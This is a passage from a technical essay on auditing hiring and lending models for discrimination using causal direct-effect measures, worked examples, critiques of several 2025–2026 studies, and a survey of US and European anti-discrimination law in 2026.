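Other researchers use path-specific effects to change a model's decisions. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2018), Nabi and Shpitser have the analyst mark the impermissible paths and then fit a model that stays close to the data while keeping the effect along those paths within a small range. Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2019) defines a decision as fair to an individual if it matches the one that person would have received had their protected attribute been different along the unfair paths only. This standard is stricter than a limit on the average effect, where opposite effects on different people can cancel, but it requires a model of each person's unobserved traits.

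### Two decompositions of the same income data

In *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) present a tool that computes the three-part split and uses a language model to write up the result. They applied it to the Adult census data, a standard fairness benchmark, to study whether people earn $50,000 or less. The share who do is about 19 percentage points higher among women than among men, and the tool attributes about 16 of these points to a direct effect of gender. This estimate assumes a causal diagram in which education is a confounder and weekly working hours are the only mediator.

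The "direct" part therefore includes gender's effect on income through all other mediators, such as occupation. Treating education as a confounder is also questionable. If gender influences how much schooling people get, education is a mediator, and the tool misclassifies its contribution. No single employer or system determines income, so even a correct direct effect would not show who discriminated.

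In another example on the same dataset, Berarducci and colleagues treat relationship status and native country as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators. The gap is now 17.4 points. The direct effect is −0.5 points and the spurious part is 16.8, or 97% of the gap. Almost all of the spurious part comes from relationship status. They conclude that there is no substantial discrimination.

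This conclusion does not follow. The original Adult data code husbands and wives separately, so relationship status partly records gender. Few if any women have the "husband" code, so a comparison within that category includes almost no women. Treating relationship status as a confounder then moves much of gender's association with income into the spurious part. The change in the raw gap from 19 to 17 points must come from data preparation or estimation, since a raw gap doesn't depend on the diagram. The contrast between the two analyses is useful because using a different list of confounders and mediators moved the direct effect from 16 points to about zero.

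### Choosing between the measures

| Measure | Question | What the auditor must assume to compute it from logs | Do the parts sum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDE(m) | How much would group matter if everyone had certificate status m? | No unlogged common cause of group and decision, or of certificate and decision; overlap | Not in general; only without interaction |
| WCDE | How much does group matter on average over a stated mix of certificate statuses? | As for CDE(m), at every m in the mix | With conditional weights, the remainder is Hoshino's implied indirect effect; with marginal weights, it can be non-zero without any mediation |
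| NDE | How much would group matter if certificates stayed as they would be in group 0? | As for the WCDE, plus no unlogged common cause of group and certificate, plus the cross-world assumption | Yes, with the matching NIE they give the total effect; adding the spurious part gives the raw gap |
| Path-specific effect | How much of the effect travels along these arrows? | As for the NDE, for every mediator involved; a correct diagram of the mediators; no recanting witness | Only if the auditor switches the paths one after another |

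An auditor who only wants to know whether the model responds to group has little reason to make the extra assumptions the NDE requires. Those assumptions become worthwhile when someone asks how much of the gap would remain after a particular change, such as removing the group field or closing the difference in certificates.

### Where "direct effect" and "direct discrimination" come apart

United States law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, and a claimant generally has to prove intent. Disparate impact concerns neutral rules that harm one group more than another without adequate justification. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, summarises the traditional steps in a disparate impact claim under Title VII, the federal employment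 discrimination statute. The claimant first shows that a specific policy caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer then shows that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. The claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

European Union law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than someone in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral criterion puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Sections 13 and 19 of the UK's Equality Act 2010 make much the same distinction. In both systems a claimant can prove direct discrimination without proving a discriminatory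 motive, and employers can justify it only in narrow circumstances.

These categories resemble direct and mediated effects, but the match fails in at least three ways. The resemblance appears in a 1996 American appeals court ruling, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, which Pearl quotes. The court asked whether someone of another race, alike in every other respect, would have received the same treatment. Pearl treats the natural direct effect as a literal translation of this test, with every other attribute of the employee as a mediator.

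The law can treat a decision based on a proxy as direct discrimination even when the protected attribute has no direct effect in the causal diagram. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), an English council gave free swimming to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Sex affected the price only through pension status, so it had no effect once pension status was fixed, but the House of Lords still found direct sex discrimination. Similarly, an American lender who chooses a postcode rule in order to exclude Black applicants engages in disparate treatment, even though the effect of race operates only through the postcode. An auditor who lists the postcode as an ordinary mediator will report a direct effect of zero.

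Whether a mediated effect is lawful depends on whether it is justified, which a causal diagram cannot show. In the example, the 16 points that pass through certificates might be lawful if the job requires the certificate and no less discriminatory test would do. Path-specific methods require the analyst to make this judgment before the calculation and to classify each path as either permitted or not. But a model may give a relevant qualification far more weight than the job warrants. The whole path then looks permitted, even though a model that gave the qualification less weight would reject fewer people from group 1 and might select equally good employees.

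Intent is separate from effect. A hiring model can learn a 10-point penalty from past decisions without anyone intending it. The direct effect is strong evidence that group membership changes the outcome, but under American law the claimant may still need evidence about what the employer knew or meant to do. An employer can also intend to discriminate and produce effects that cancel to an average of zero.

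### The law in late 2026

Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed US federal agencies to remove disparate impact from guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to the consumer advocacy group NCLC. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* says the rule removes the "effects test" and states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The test had been in the regulation since 1977. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) gives 21 July 2026 as the rule's effective date.

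The same rule bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex as the common characteristic in special purpose credit programmes, which lenders had used to widen access for disadvantaged groups. A direct effect that favours such a group can therefore also create legal risk, which is another reason for an audit to report the effect's sign.

In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) announced a challenge to the rule on 29 October, brought in federal court in Massachusetts by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association. It was the second such suit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

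In employment, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion on 9 June 2026 that calls the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC's) disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. Knappenberger reports that the office would limit liability to practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". It would presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are job-related, and would require claimants to show that the challenged practice, not outside factors, caused the disparity. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has submitted a proposal to rescind the guidelines for White House review.

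Both sides could use a causal audit under that stricter causation test. An employer could point out that the difference in certificates arose before anyone applied. A claimant could answer that the employer's certificate requirement turned this difference into rejections. The opinion also cannot repeal the disparate impact provision that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, and it does not bind the courts, which must still apply that provision when private claimants sue.

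Other agencies have also pulled back from disparate-impact liability. The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). By August, the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

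States can go in the other direction, as New Jersey did by adopting a disparate-impact rule. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes the lenders' complaint that the rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices. In causal terms, the lenders fear that they can shrink a mediated effect only by adding a direct one. That is sometimes true, but a lender can also drop a mediator or reduce its weight for every applicant, without using race in individual decisions.

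Federal regulators in the United States now examine credit models mainly for disparate treatment, and a direct effect is useful but incomplete evidence of it. A bank that uses the same model in Newark, Paris and London still needs to know how much of the gap passes through income or postcode, and whether it can justify using those variables.

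## What the log must contain for the split to be identified

A deployment log identifies a controlled direct effect only under four conditions: no unlogged common cause of group and decision, no unlogged common cause of certificate and decision, overlap, and a single stable version of the model. An auditor can check overlap and model stability from the log, provided it records versions. The two conditions about common causes are harder to check because the evidence against them would be in fields the log lacks.

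### Four conditions for a controlled direct effect

Among applicants with the same confounders C, group must be unrelated to Y(a,m), the decision an applicant would receive with group a and certificate status m. An unlogged common cause of group and decision violates this condition. For example, where an applicant's parents lived comes before both race and schooling, and a model that reads school names on résumés will respond to it. The log needs to record either where the parents lived or the related information the model uses, such as school names. The condition is easier to meet for sex, since few things influence both a person's sex and a hiring decision.

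Certificate status must also be unrelated to Y(a,m) among applicants of the same group with the same confounder values, which assigning group at random would not guarantee. In *Statistical Learning in Mediation Analysis*, Benkeser, Díaz and Carone (2021) say this condition is often the more dubious of the two. Suppose experienced applicants earn the certificate more often and the model reads experience from the résumé, but the log records only the certificate. Experience is then an unlogged common cause of the mediator and the decision.

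Both conditions are easier to meet for an automated decision than for a human one, because there is no complete record of everything a recruiter, for example, learned from meeting an applicant. A model's decision depends only on the fields it reads, so if the log stores all of them, any common cause can affect the decision only through a logged field. The complete input record, including free text and derived features, is therefore the most useful thing an auditor can request.

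Overlap means both groups occur at every combination of certificate status and confounders that the estimate uses. If the log has no uncertified group 1 applicants from the north, it has no information on the model's decisions about them, and a regression will extrapolate from other applicants. Counting the applicants from each group at each combination shows any gaps before anyone fits the regression.

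The choice of weights affects how much overlap the auditor needs. If every northerner in both groups holds the certificate, the log can't identify CDE(0), which depends on how northerners would fare without one. A weighted controlled direct effect with marginal weights includes CDE(0), so the log can't identify it either. Conditional weights give uncertified northerners a weight of zero, so the estimate doesn't need data on them.

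Finally, Y(a,m) has to mean the same thing for every row. Suppose a vendor replaces a model that advances 60% of applicants with one that advances 40%, and neither uses group. If each version handles 1,000 applicants, and group 1 makes up 30% of the first thousand and 60% of the second, then group 1 advances at 47% overall and group 0 at 53%. The six-point gap arises only because group 1 applied mostly after the change. With a version field, the auditor can treat the version as a confounder or audit each version separately. A fixed-length shortlist causes a related problem, because one applicant's result then depends on who else applied.

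Under these conditions the adjustment formula gives the controlled direct effect:

CDE(m) = Σ_c P(c) { E[Y given A=1, M=m, c] − E[Y given A=0, M=m, c] }

The difference in braces is the cell effect d(m,c). The derivation takes four steps, and each of the two conditions about unlogged causes enters at one of them:

1. Averaging over confounders gives E[Y(a,m)] = Σ_c P(c) E[Y(a,m) given c].
2. Group is unrelated to Y(a,m) given c, so E[Y(a,m) given c] = E[Y(a,m) given A=a, c].
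3. Certificate status is unrelated to Y(a,m) given group and c, so this equals E[Y(a,m) given A=a, M=m, c].
4. These applicants really did have group a and status m, so their logged decision is Y(a,m), and the average is E[Y given A=a, M=m, c].

The natural direct effect (NDE) needs two conditions that the controlled direct effect does not. First, no unlogged cause may affect both group and certificate, because the NDE's weights, P(m given A=0, c), must match the certificates everyone would hold as members of group 0. Second, the cross-world assumption must hold. If family background is linked to group and to who can pay for the course, but affects the decision only through the certificate, the formula for CDE(m) is still correct.

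Software can make these conditions easy to overlook. Berarducci and colleagues note that all the effects in their tool can be computed from observational data, but this is true only because the standard fairness model assumes there are no relevant hidden common causes. If such causes existed, the tool would still output the same figures for the same log.

### An unlogged cause that looks like a direct effect

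A small example shows how large the error can be. Half the applicants belong to each group, A, and half of each group has relevant experience, U, which the log omits. The model advances everyone with experience and nobody else, so neither group nor certificate, M, affects the decision. Experience makes the certificate more likely, and membership of group 1 makes it less likely: P(M=1) = 0.5 + 0.4U − 0.3A.

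| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced applicants who hold a certificate | 90% | 60% | |
| Inexperienced applicants who hold a certificate | 50% | 20% | |
| Certificate holders who advance | 64.3% | 75.0% | +10.7 |
| Non-holders who advance | 16.7% | 33.3% | +16.7 |
| All who advance | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Overall, 55% of applicants hold the certificate, so marginal weights give 0.55 × 10.7 + 0.45 × 16.7 = +13.4 points in favour of group 1. In group 0 the share is 70%, and the weights P(m given A=0) give +12.5. An auditor who used the second set of weights would also find an indirect effect of −12.5 through the certificate, for a total effect of zero. The direct, indirect and total effects are all actually zero, and more data would narrow the confidence intervals without removing the bias in the direct and indirect estimates.

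The certificate is again a collider, with experience replacing region from the earlier example, so group 1 certificate holders are more often experienced than group 0 holders. Group 1 non-holders are also more often experienced than group 0 non-holders, because lacking the certificate is stronger evidence of inexperience in group 0, where most people have one. If the log recorded experience, comparing people with equal experience would show no difference between the groups in any cell.

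The same error can hide discrimination of about that size. Suppose the model rejects one in five experienced applicants from group 1 because of their group. The true direct effect is −10 points, and 40% of group 1 advances, compared with 50% of group 0. With the weights P(m given A=0), the formula gives a direct effect of exactly zero and attributes the whole 10-point gap to certificates. With marginal weights, the estimated direct effect favors group 1 by two points. An employer could present either result in good faith as evidence that the model's decisions do not depend on group.

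### A mortgage study that omits the condition

*Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) applies a decomposition of this kind to 89,465 applications for conventional home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022. Lenders denied 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants. The paper attributes 77% of a 7.9-point gap to four mediators (debt-to-income ratio, loan-to-value ratio, income and credit score) and describes the other 23%, or 1.9 points, as a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination.

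The raw gap is 7.5 points. The 7.9 figure is the sum of the direct and indirect effects estimated from a sample of 30,000 applications, and the 95% confidence interval for the direct effect is 0.1 to 3.6 points. These details matter less than the problem of identification.

The study estimates interventional effects. An interventional direct effect compares the two groups after giving each applicant a mediator value drawn at random from group 0's distribution among people with the same confounders. The random draw replaces each person's own M(0), so the cross-world assumption is unnecessary. Rajamanickam says these effects can also be computed when unlogged variables, such as inherited wealth, neighbourhood disinvestment, school quality and wage discrimination, affect both the mediators and the decision.

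The proof does not support this. It moves directly from E[Y(a,m) given A=a, w] to E[Y given A=a, M=m, w], where w denotes the logged confounders, and cites overlap and consistency as justification. Consistency means that the logged decision is the potential outcome for the values that occurred, so it covers only people who have mediator value m. Extending the result to everyone in group a is step 3 of the derivation above, which requires the condition that the study drops. In the hiring example, half of all group 0 applicants would advance if everyone held a certificate, but 64.3% of the group 0 applicants who hold one advance.

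Benkeser and colleagues list that condition as one of three independence conditions for interventional effects and use it on a separate line of their proof. Rajamanickam credits Iván Díaz, one of Benkeser's coauthors, with co-introducing the framework and cites Nguyen and colleagues for its later development. Nguyen and colleagues, however, say they mostly set aside questions of identification.

The hiring example meets all of the study's stated assumptions if Y = 1 now means denial. Group is independent of the potential decisions and the potential mediators, and both groups occur. A higher mediator value must also never lower anyone's chance of denial, which holds here because the mediator has no effect. The argument for a lower bound also depends on group 1 tending to have higher mediator values. Coding the mediator as *lacking* the certificate satisfies this condition without changing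 the estimate. The method would then give a lower bound of 12.5 points of direct discrimination for a lender who ignores race. If every arrow in the study's diagram must represent some effect, we can add tiny effects of group and mediator without changing the result much.

The lower bound can fail even if the interventional effect is known exactly. Suppose half the applicants would have high debt whatever their race, and the other half would have it only if they were Black. The lender approves everyone in the second group. In the first group, it denies all Black applicants but denies white applicants only if their debt is high. If each person keeps the debt they would have if white, race changes no decision, so the NDE is zero. The interventional effect is computed after reassigning those debts at random across all applicants. Half of the first group then get low debt, and the lender would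 approve them if they were white and deny them if they were Black. The interventional effect is therefore 25 points, which is 25 points too high to be a lower bound on the NDE.

The log doesn't show whether the true direct effect in New York was smaller or larger than 1.9 points, because inherited wealth could bias the estimate in either direction. Wealth would tend to lower both an applicant's loan-to-value ratio and the chance of denial. If it were otherwise unrelated to race, the collider mechanism would make the direct effect look too small. But wealth does differ by race, and a lender who responds to it will deny more Black applicants at the same logged ratios, which raises the estimate.

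Lenders report mortgage applications under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), but the public file excludes credit scores and the results of automated underwriting systems, which evaluate applications for lenders (CFPB, *Disclosure of Loan-Level HMDA Data*, 2019). The file also gives some debt-to-income ratios only as ranges, such as 20% to under 30%. Because the file lacks credit scores, Rajamanickam imputed each applicant's score quintile from the interest rate if the loan was approved and from the recorded reason for denial if it was denied.

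Imputing credit scores from the lender's stated reasons for rejection makes the mediator depend on the decision. Suppose a lender rejects a Black applicant because of race and gives poor credit history as the reason. The applicant is then assigned a low credit score, and the analysis counts the rejection as an effect of credit. Rajamanickam calls the problem classical measurement error that probably biases the indirect effect towards zero. But classical error is random noise unrelated to the outcome, and this error depends on the outcome because the score is imputed from the reason for rejection. It can therefore inflate the indirect effect, of which Rajamanickam attributes 1.6 points to credit scores.

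Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used better data, combining confidential application records with the recommendations of race-blind underwriting systems. Observable risk factors explained most of the racial gap in denials, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. The underwriting data also showed that lenders had information on risk that the researchers lacked, and that this information explained at least part of the remainder. The remainder is about as large as Rajamanickam's direct effect of 1.9 points, so an unlogged risk factor could plausibly account for some or all of that effect.

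### Confounders that group itself affects

Logging experience solves the problem in the hiring example because group has no effect on experience. If group did affect experience, perhaps through earlier discrimination at work, experience would confound the relationship between certificate and decision and also lie on a path from group to decision. Adjusting for it in the ordinary way would then remove part of the effect the auditor wants to measure.

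Benkeser and colleagues give a numerical example that can easily be adapted to a model audit. Group 1 has two years of experience on average and group 0 has one. Experience makes the certificate more likely, and the model's score is 1 point, plus 1 for the certificate, plus 2 for each year of experience. If everyone has the same certificate status, group 1 scores 2 points higher on average because of its extra year of experience, so the controlled direct effect is 2 at either certificate status. A regression of the score on group, certificate and experience gives group a coefficient of zero, since it compares people with equal experience. Leaving out experience brings back the collider problem and gives a coefficient of about 1.7.

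The sequential g-formula, which comes from research on treatments that change over time, avoids both errors. Write Z for the confounder that group affects:

E[Y(a,m)] = Σ_c P(c) Σ_z P(z given A=a, c) E[Y given A=a, M=m, Z=z, c]

The auditor predicts the score from all the variables, then sets the certificate to m and averages the predictions over the distribution of experience in group a. In the example, group 1 averages 1 + m + 2 × 2 = 5 + m and group 0 averages 1 + m + 2 × 1 = 3 + m. The difference is 2 points, which is correct. In a simulation of 5,000 cases with nearly the same set-up, an equivalent weighting method gave 1.95 with the certificate and 2.18 without it.

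There must now be no unlogged variable that affects both the certificate and the decision once the auditor also accounts for Z. An unlogged variable can still affect both Z and the decision without biasing the result, as long as it affects the certificate only through Z. Natural ability, for example, could influence both experience and the score in this way. Overlap becomes harder to achieve, because each group needs both certified and uncertified members at every level of experience that occurs in it.

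An auditor who doesn't want the effect through experience to count as direct can list experience as a second mediator. The plain formula then applies with both certificate and experience held fixed, and the direct effect in the example is zero.

The NDE cannot be fixed in a comparable way. It combines the certificate a person would hold in group 0 with the decision they would receive in group 1, and each depends on the experience they would have in the corresponding group. Unlogged traits link the two amounts of experience, and no person's log records both, so the cross-world assumption fails.

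The two applicant pools from the discussion of recanting witnesses illustrate the consequence, with college in place of experience. No experiment on attendance can distinguish the pools, but the NDE is +17 points in one and zero in the other. In both pools, CDE(0) is −17 points and CDE(1) is zero. But only an experiment could reveal CDE(0), because everyone in these pools who attends college earns the certificate, so a log would contain no uncertified graduates.

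Extra assumptions can sometimes recover the natural direct effect (NDE). Suppose everyone who would attend college as a member of group 1 would also attend as a member of group 0. The attendance rates then determine how many people would attend in both groups, in group 0 only, or in neither. *On Identification of Natural Direct Effects* (Tchetgen Tchetgen and VanderWeele, 2012) examines when the NDE can be identified in this situation. The auditor could also switch to interventional effects, for which Benkeser and colleagues give a version of the g-formula, but the direct and indirect parts then no longer add up to the ordinary total effect.

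### Bounds when the data do not settle the answer

An auditor who suspects an unlogged cause of certificate and decision can still calculate the range of effects that the log allows. Assume only that group shares no unlogged cause with the decision. Applicants in group a who hold status m show what they receive with it, and the others might all advance or all fail under that status. The share of group a that would advance with status m therefore lies between

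P(Y=1, M=m given A=a) and P(Y=1, M=m given A=a) + P(M≠m given A=a)

In the example with unlogged experience, this gives ranges for people with certificates of 45% to 75% in group 0 and 30% to 90% in group 1. CDE(1) could be anywhere from −45 to +45 points, and CDE(0) from −55 to +55. Both ranges include the true value of zero, but they also include severe discrimination in either direction.

The ranges shrink when nearly everyone has the same mediator value. If 95% of both groups held certificates, and 70% of group 0 holders advanced against 50% of group 1 holders, CDE(1) would lie between −24 and −14 percentage points. The auditor could then report a penalty for group 1 without assuming anything about what else affects certificates.

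Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, automated the search for such ranges. Their algorithm uses a causal discovery method to find diagrams that fit the data, and the analyst removes those that conflict with background knowledge. The algorithm then samples many complete causal models, including hidden variables, that agree with the data and the remaining diagrams. Rho et al. prove that a limited number of hidden states can represent every possible value of the effect when the logged variables are discrete. The output is the range that contains 95% of the sampled effects.

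In a simulation with 50,000 cases, the ranges contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects. Rho and colleagues then studied COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and asked what affects the chance of a score above 5:

| Attribute | Direct effect, in points | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Race (African-American or other) | 0 | The chosen diagram has no causal path from race to the score |
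| Age (from under 30 to over 30) | −23.5 to +0.1 | Range estimated for defendants under 30 |
| Sex | 0 | The chosen diagram has no direct arrow from sex to the score |

The zero for race is an assumption of the analysis. African-American defendants were about 25 points more likely to get a high score, and the diagram attributes this gap entirely to the spurious part, which has a range of 23.5 to 27.7 points. Someone who thinks race affects prior convictions, for instance through policing, would reject the diagram and therefore the zero. For age, Rho and colleagues conclude that the direct effect is negative, but their range for the same arrow averaged over all defendants is −0.4 to +9.8 points, so the sign is unsettled.

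These ranges also differ from the worst-case bounds above, because a value outside a 95% range may still be consistent with the data. How often the algorithm samples such a value depends partly on the starting distribution over hidden variables. An auditor who needs a guarantee should report the extremes, which Rho and colleagues suggest approximating with the smallest and largest sampled values.

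### Sensitivity analysis

Worst-case bounds are often too wide to be useful, but an auditor may be able to rule out the most extreme unlogged causes. In a sensitivity analysis, the conclusion depends on how strong the auditor assumes the unlogged cause to be. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) does this for direct, indirect and spurious effects. The auditor sets a limit on the confounding, which gives a highest and lowest possible value for each unknown probability in the formula. Combining these values gives upper and lower bounds on each effect.

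*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) builds the same idea into a compliance test. On the German Credit data, with sex as the protected attribute, it estimates harm along the direct path at 0.204. The lower limit stays at or above 0.172 for every level of confounding tried. This range is more informative than a single estimate, but how much reassurance it gives depends on how realistic the highest level tried is. One way to judge this is to compare that level with the strength of a variable in the log, such as income.

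The E-value is the smallest association, measured as a risk ratio, that an unlogged cause would need to have with both the protected attribute and the decision to explain away an estimated effect. For an estimated risk ratio RR above 1, the E-value is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

Rajamanickam reports an E-value of 1.68 for the mortgage study, based on a risk ratio of about 1.2 (a direct effect of 1.9 points on a base of 9.5%). An unlogged cause that was 1.68 times as common among Black applicants and made denial 1.68 times as likely could account for the whole estimate. Rajamanickam suggests that values well above 2 indicate robustness, and this estimate falls below that. The E-value is only about 1.1 at the lower end of the confidence interval, 0.1 points.

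This E-value also covers the wrong kind of hidden cause, namely variables associated with race before conditioning on the mediators. Experience in the hiring example has no such association, so by this measure it could not explain any of the effect, yet it produces a false effect of 12.5 points. The association appears only when the auditor compares people with the same certificate status. Experience is then 1.17 times as common in group 1 among certificate holders and twice as common among the rest. A sensitivity analysis for a direct effect therefore has to vary the strength of causes shared by mediator and decision, as well as causes shared by group and decision.

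### What behaviour reveals about an internal model

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds for a different target, direct discrimination in an AI agent's internal causal model. The agent chooses decisions according to the utility this model predicts for each one. The model contains direct discrimination if the utility it predicts for a decision would change if the protected attribute changed and all other variables stayed fixed. The bounds are for an observer who sees the results of every possible decision in one environment, where the model's predictions are accurate.

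Observing behaviour only narrows the direct effect to a range that always includes zero. With utility measured from 0 to 1, the effect could lie anywhere between −1 and +1 before any observation, a range of width 2. For people with characteristics c, observation reduces the width to 2 − P(c), which is still 1.95 for a combination found in 5% of cases. Counterfactual fairness compares a person's expected utility with what it would have been had they belonged to the other group, letting their other traits change accordingly. The range for this difference always has width 1 and also includes zero. Behaviour alone can therefore never prove that the internal model discriminates in either sense.

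The bounds are so wide partly because Bellot and colleagues allow hidden common causes of the protected attribute and the utility. The bounds also concern what the agent's internal model predicts, whereas a hiring audit tests whether the decision itself changes with group. If the log holds every input to the hiring model and both groups are present in each cell, the auditor can determine this without knowing anything about an internal model.

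## When the direct effect varies with mediators and confounders together

Even when mediators and confounders interact, an auditor can calculate each direct-effect measure correctly if the log holds group, certificate, region and decision, and both groups occur in every cell. But the measures can differ widely. In the hiring example, the same log gives a direct effect of 0, −12 or −13.6 points, depending on how the auditor averages the cell effects d(m,c).

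### Three meanings of the phrase

In its weakest sense, "mediator–confounder interaction" means that M depends on C, as when region affects who holds a certificate. This is ordinary confounding, and comparing applicants within each region deals with it. Lin and colleagues seem to use the phrase mostly in this sense.

Certificate and region may also interact in the decision in the same way for both groups. If the model gives a bonus to certified northerners regardless of group, the bonus enters both terms of d(m,c) and cancels, so it does not change the direct effect. But a regression that omits this interaction can still estimate the direct effect incorrectly. Suppose a model advances only certified northerners. In the south, 50% of each group holds a certificate, while in the north 50% of group 0 and 10% of group 1 do. With equal numbers in every combination of group and region, a linear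 regression of the decision on group, certificate and region gives group a coefficient of −11.4 points, although the model does not use group. Adding a certificate-by-region term brings the coefficient to zero.

In the remaining sense of the phrase, the cell effect d(m,c) depends on certificate and region jointly, so a certificate changes the direct effect by a different amount in the north than in the south.

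Such a pattern can arise without anyone designing it. Suppose a score starts at −2, adds 2 for a certificate and 2 for the north, and subtracts 1 for group 1, and the chance of advancing is a logistic function of the score. The score contains no interactions, yet being in group 1 lowers that chance by 7 percentage points for uncertified southerners, 15 for certified northerners, and 23 for everyone else, because the logistic curve is steepest in the middle. Whether effects are additive therefore depends on the scale. What follows uses percentage points, the scale of selection rates.

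### The gap between the two weightings

Both versions of the weighted controlled direct effect (WCDE) average the same cell effects, and only the weights differ: P(c) times P(m given c) in the conditional version, P(c) times P(m) in the marginal one. Subtracting one average from the other gives

conditional WCDE − marginal WCDE = Σ_c Σ_m P(c) [P(m given c) − P(m)] d(m,c)

If M and C are independent, the bracket is zero in every cell and the gap disappears. It also disappears if the cell effect is a function of m plus a function of c, d(m,c) = f(m) + g(c), which we can check one part at a time:

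1. The f part is Σ_m f(m) Σ_c P(c) [P(m given c) − P(m)]. Averaging P(m given c) over the regions gives P(m), so the inner sum is zero for every m.
2. The g part is Σ_c P(c) g(c) Σ_m [P(m given c) − P(m)]. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so the inner sum is zero for every c.

A gap therefore needs both a link between certificate and region and a direct effect that varies with the two jointly. When M and C each take two values, the formula shortens to

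gap = Cov(M,C) × [d(0,0) + d(1,1) − d(0,1) − d(1,0)]

where Cov(M,C), the covariance, is P(M=1, C=1) − P(M=1)P(C=1). The earlier example of a 20-point penalty on uncertified southerners had a covariance of 0.1 (with C = 1 for the north) and a bracket of −20, hence the 2-point difference between −3 and −5. The logistic score has a bracket of about +24 points. If certificates and regions are linked as they are in the hiring example, where the covariance is 0.15, marginal weights give −17.1 points and conditional weights −13.5.

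The natural direct effect (NDE) averages the cell effects too, but with group 0's certificates. Ghassami (2026), in *Model-Robust Direct Effect Under Confounder-Mediator Ambiguity*, derives its exact distance from the conditional average. For a certificate that people either hold or lack,

conditional WCDE − NDE = Σ_c P(c) [d(1,c) − d(0,c)] [P(M=1 given c) − P(M=1 given A=0, c)]

This difference is zero if group does not affect certificates, or if the direct effect within each region is the same with and without a certificate. Additive cell effects are not enough to make it zero, because f(m) can still vary with the certificate.

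| How d(m,c) varies | CDE(m) at different m | Marginal and conditional WCDE | NDE | Regression without group interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Equal | Agree | Agrees with both | Agrees |
| With c only | Equal | Agree | Agrees with both | Can differ |
| As f(m) + g(c) | Differ | Agree | Can differ | Can differ |
| Jointly | Usually differ, but can coincide | Can differ | Can differ from both | Can differ |

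If the effect varies only with the certificate, the additive row applies, with g(c) constant. The last column relies on the regression at least fitting group 0's advancement rates, and the group-blind example above shows that it may not.

### The hiring example in full

Half the applicants belong to each group, and half of each group lives in the north (C = 1). In the north, 90% of group 0 and 70% of group 1 hold the certificate. In the south, 30% and 10% do. The model advances 50% of group 0 applicants without the certificate and 70% of those with it, in both regions. Group 1's rates are 20 percentage points lower than these for applicants with the usual certificate status for their region (holding it in the north, lacking it in the south) and 20 points higher for the rest.

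| Cell | Share of applicants | Group 0 advance | Group 1 advance | d(m,c), in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, no certificate | 40% | 50% | 30% | −20 |
| South, certificate | 10% | 70% | 90% | +20 |
| North, no certificate | 10% | 50% | 70% | +20 |
| North, certificate | 40% | 70% | 50% | −20 |

These rates produce the 62% and 46% with which the example began, and so the total effect of −16 points. Since every cell effect is either −20 or +20, each measure depends only on how much weight it puts on the two negative cells:

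| Measure | Weight on the cells with −20 | Result, in points |
|---|---|---|
| CDE(0) | 50% | 0 |
| CDE(1) | 50% | 0 |
| Marginal WCDE | 50% | 0 |
| Conditional WCDE | 80% | −12 |
| NDE | 80% | −12 |
| Linear regression without interactions | 84% | −13.6 |

The zeros are correct for hypothetical interventions. If the employer paid for everyone's certificate, both groups would advance at 70%, so CDE(1) is zero, although group 1's 70% averages 90% in the south and 50% in the north. If a lottery handed out the same number of certificates without regard to region, the average direct effect would again be zero, which is the marginal WCDE. But four in five actual applicants were in a cell where belonging to group 1 lowers the advancement rate by 20 percentage points.

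The choice also changes what the auditor concludes about certificates. Subtracting the NDE of −12 from the total effect of −16 leaves an indirect effect of −4 points. This is correct because group 1's certificate rate is 20 points lower and a certificate is worth 20 points to group 0. An auditor who subtracts the marginal WCDE instead would attribute all 16 points to certificates. The employer would then defend its certificate requirement, even though three quarters of the gap comes from the model's use of group.

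The conditional WCDE and the NDE agree only because the two regions happen to be equally large. With group 0's certificates, the direct effect is −8 in the south and −16 in the north, which averages to −12. With the pooled certificates, it is −12 in both regions. If three quarters of applicants in each group came from the north, the marginal WCDE would be −3, the conditional WCDE −12 and the NDE −14.

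### When a constant controlled effect misleads

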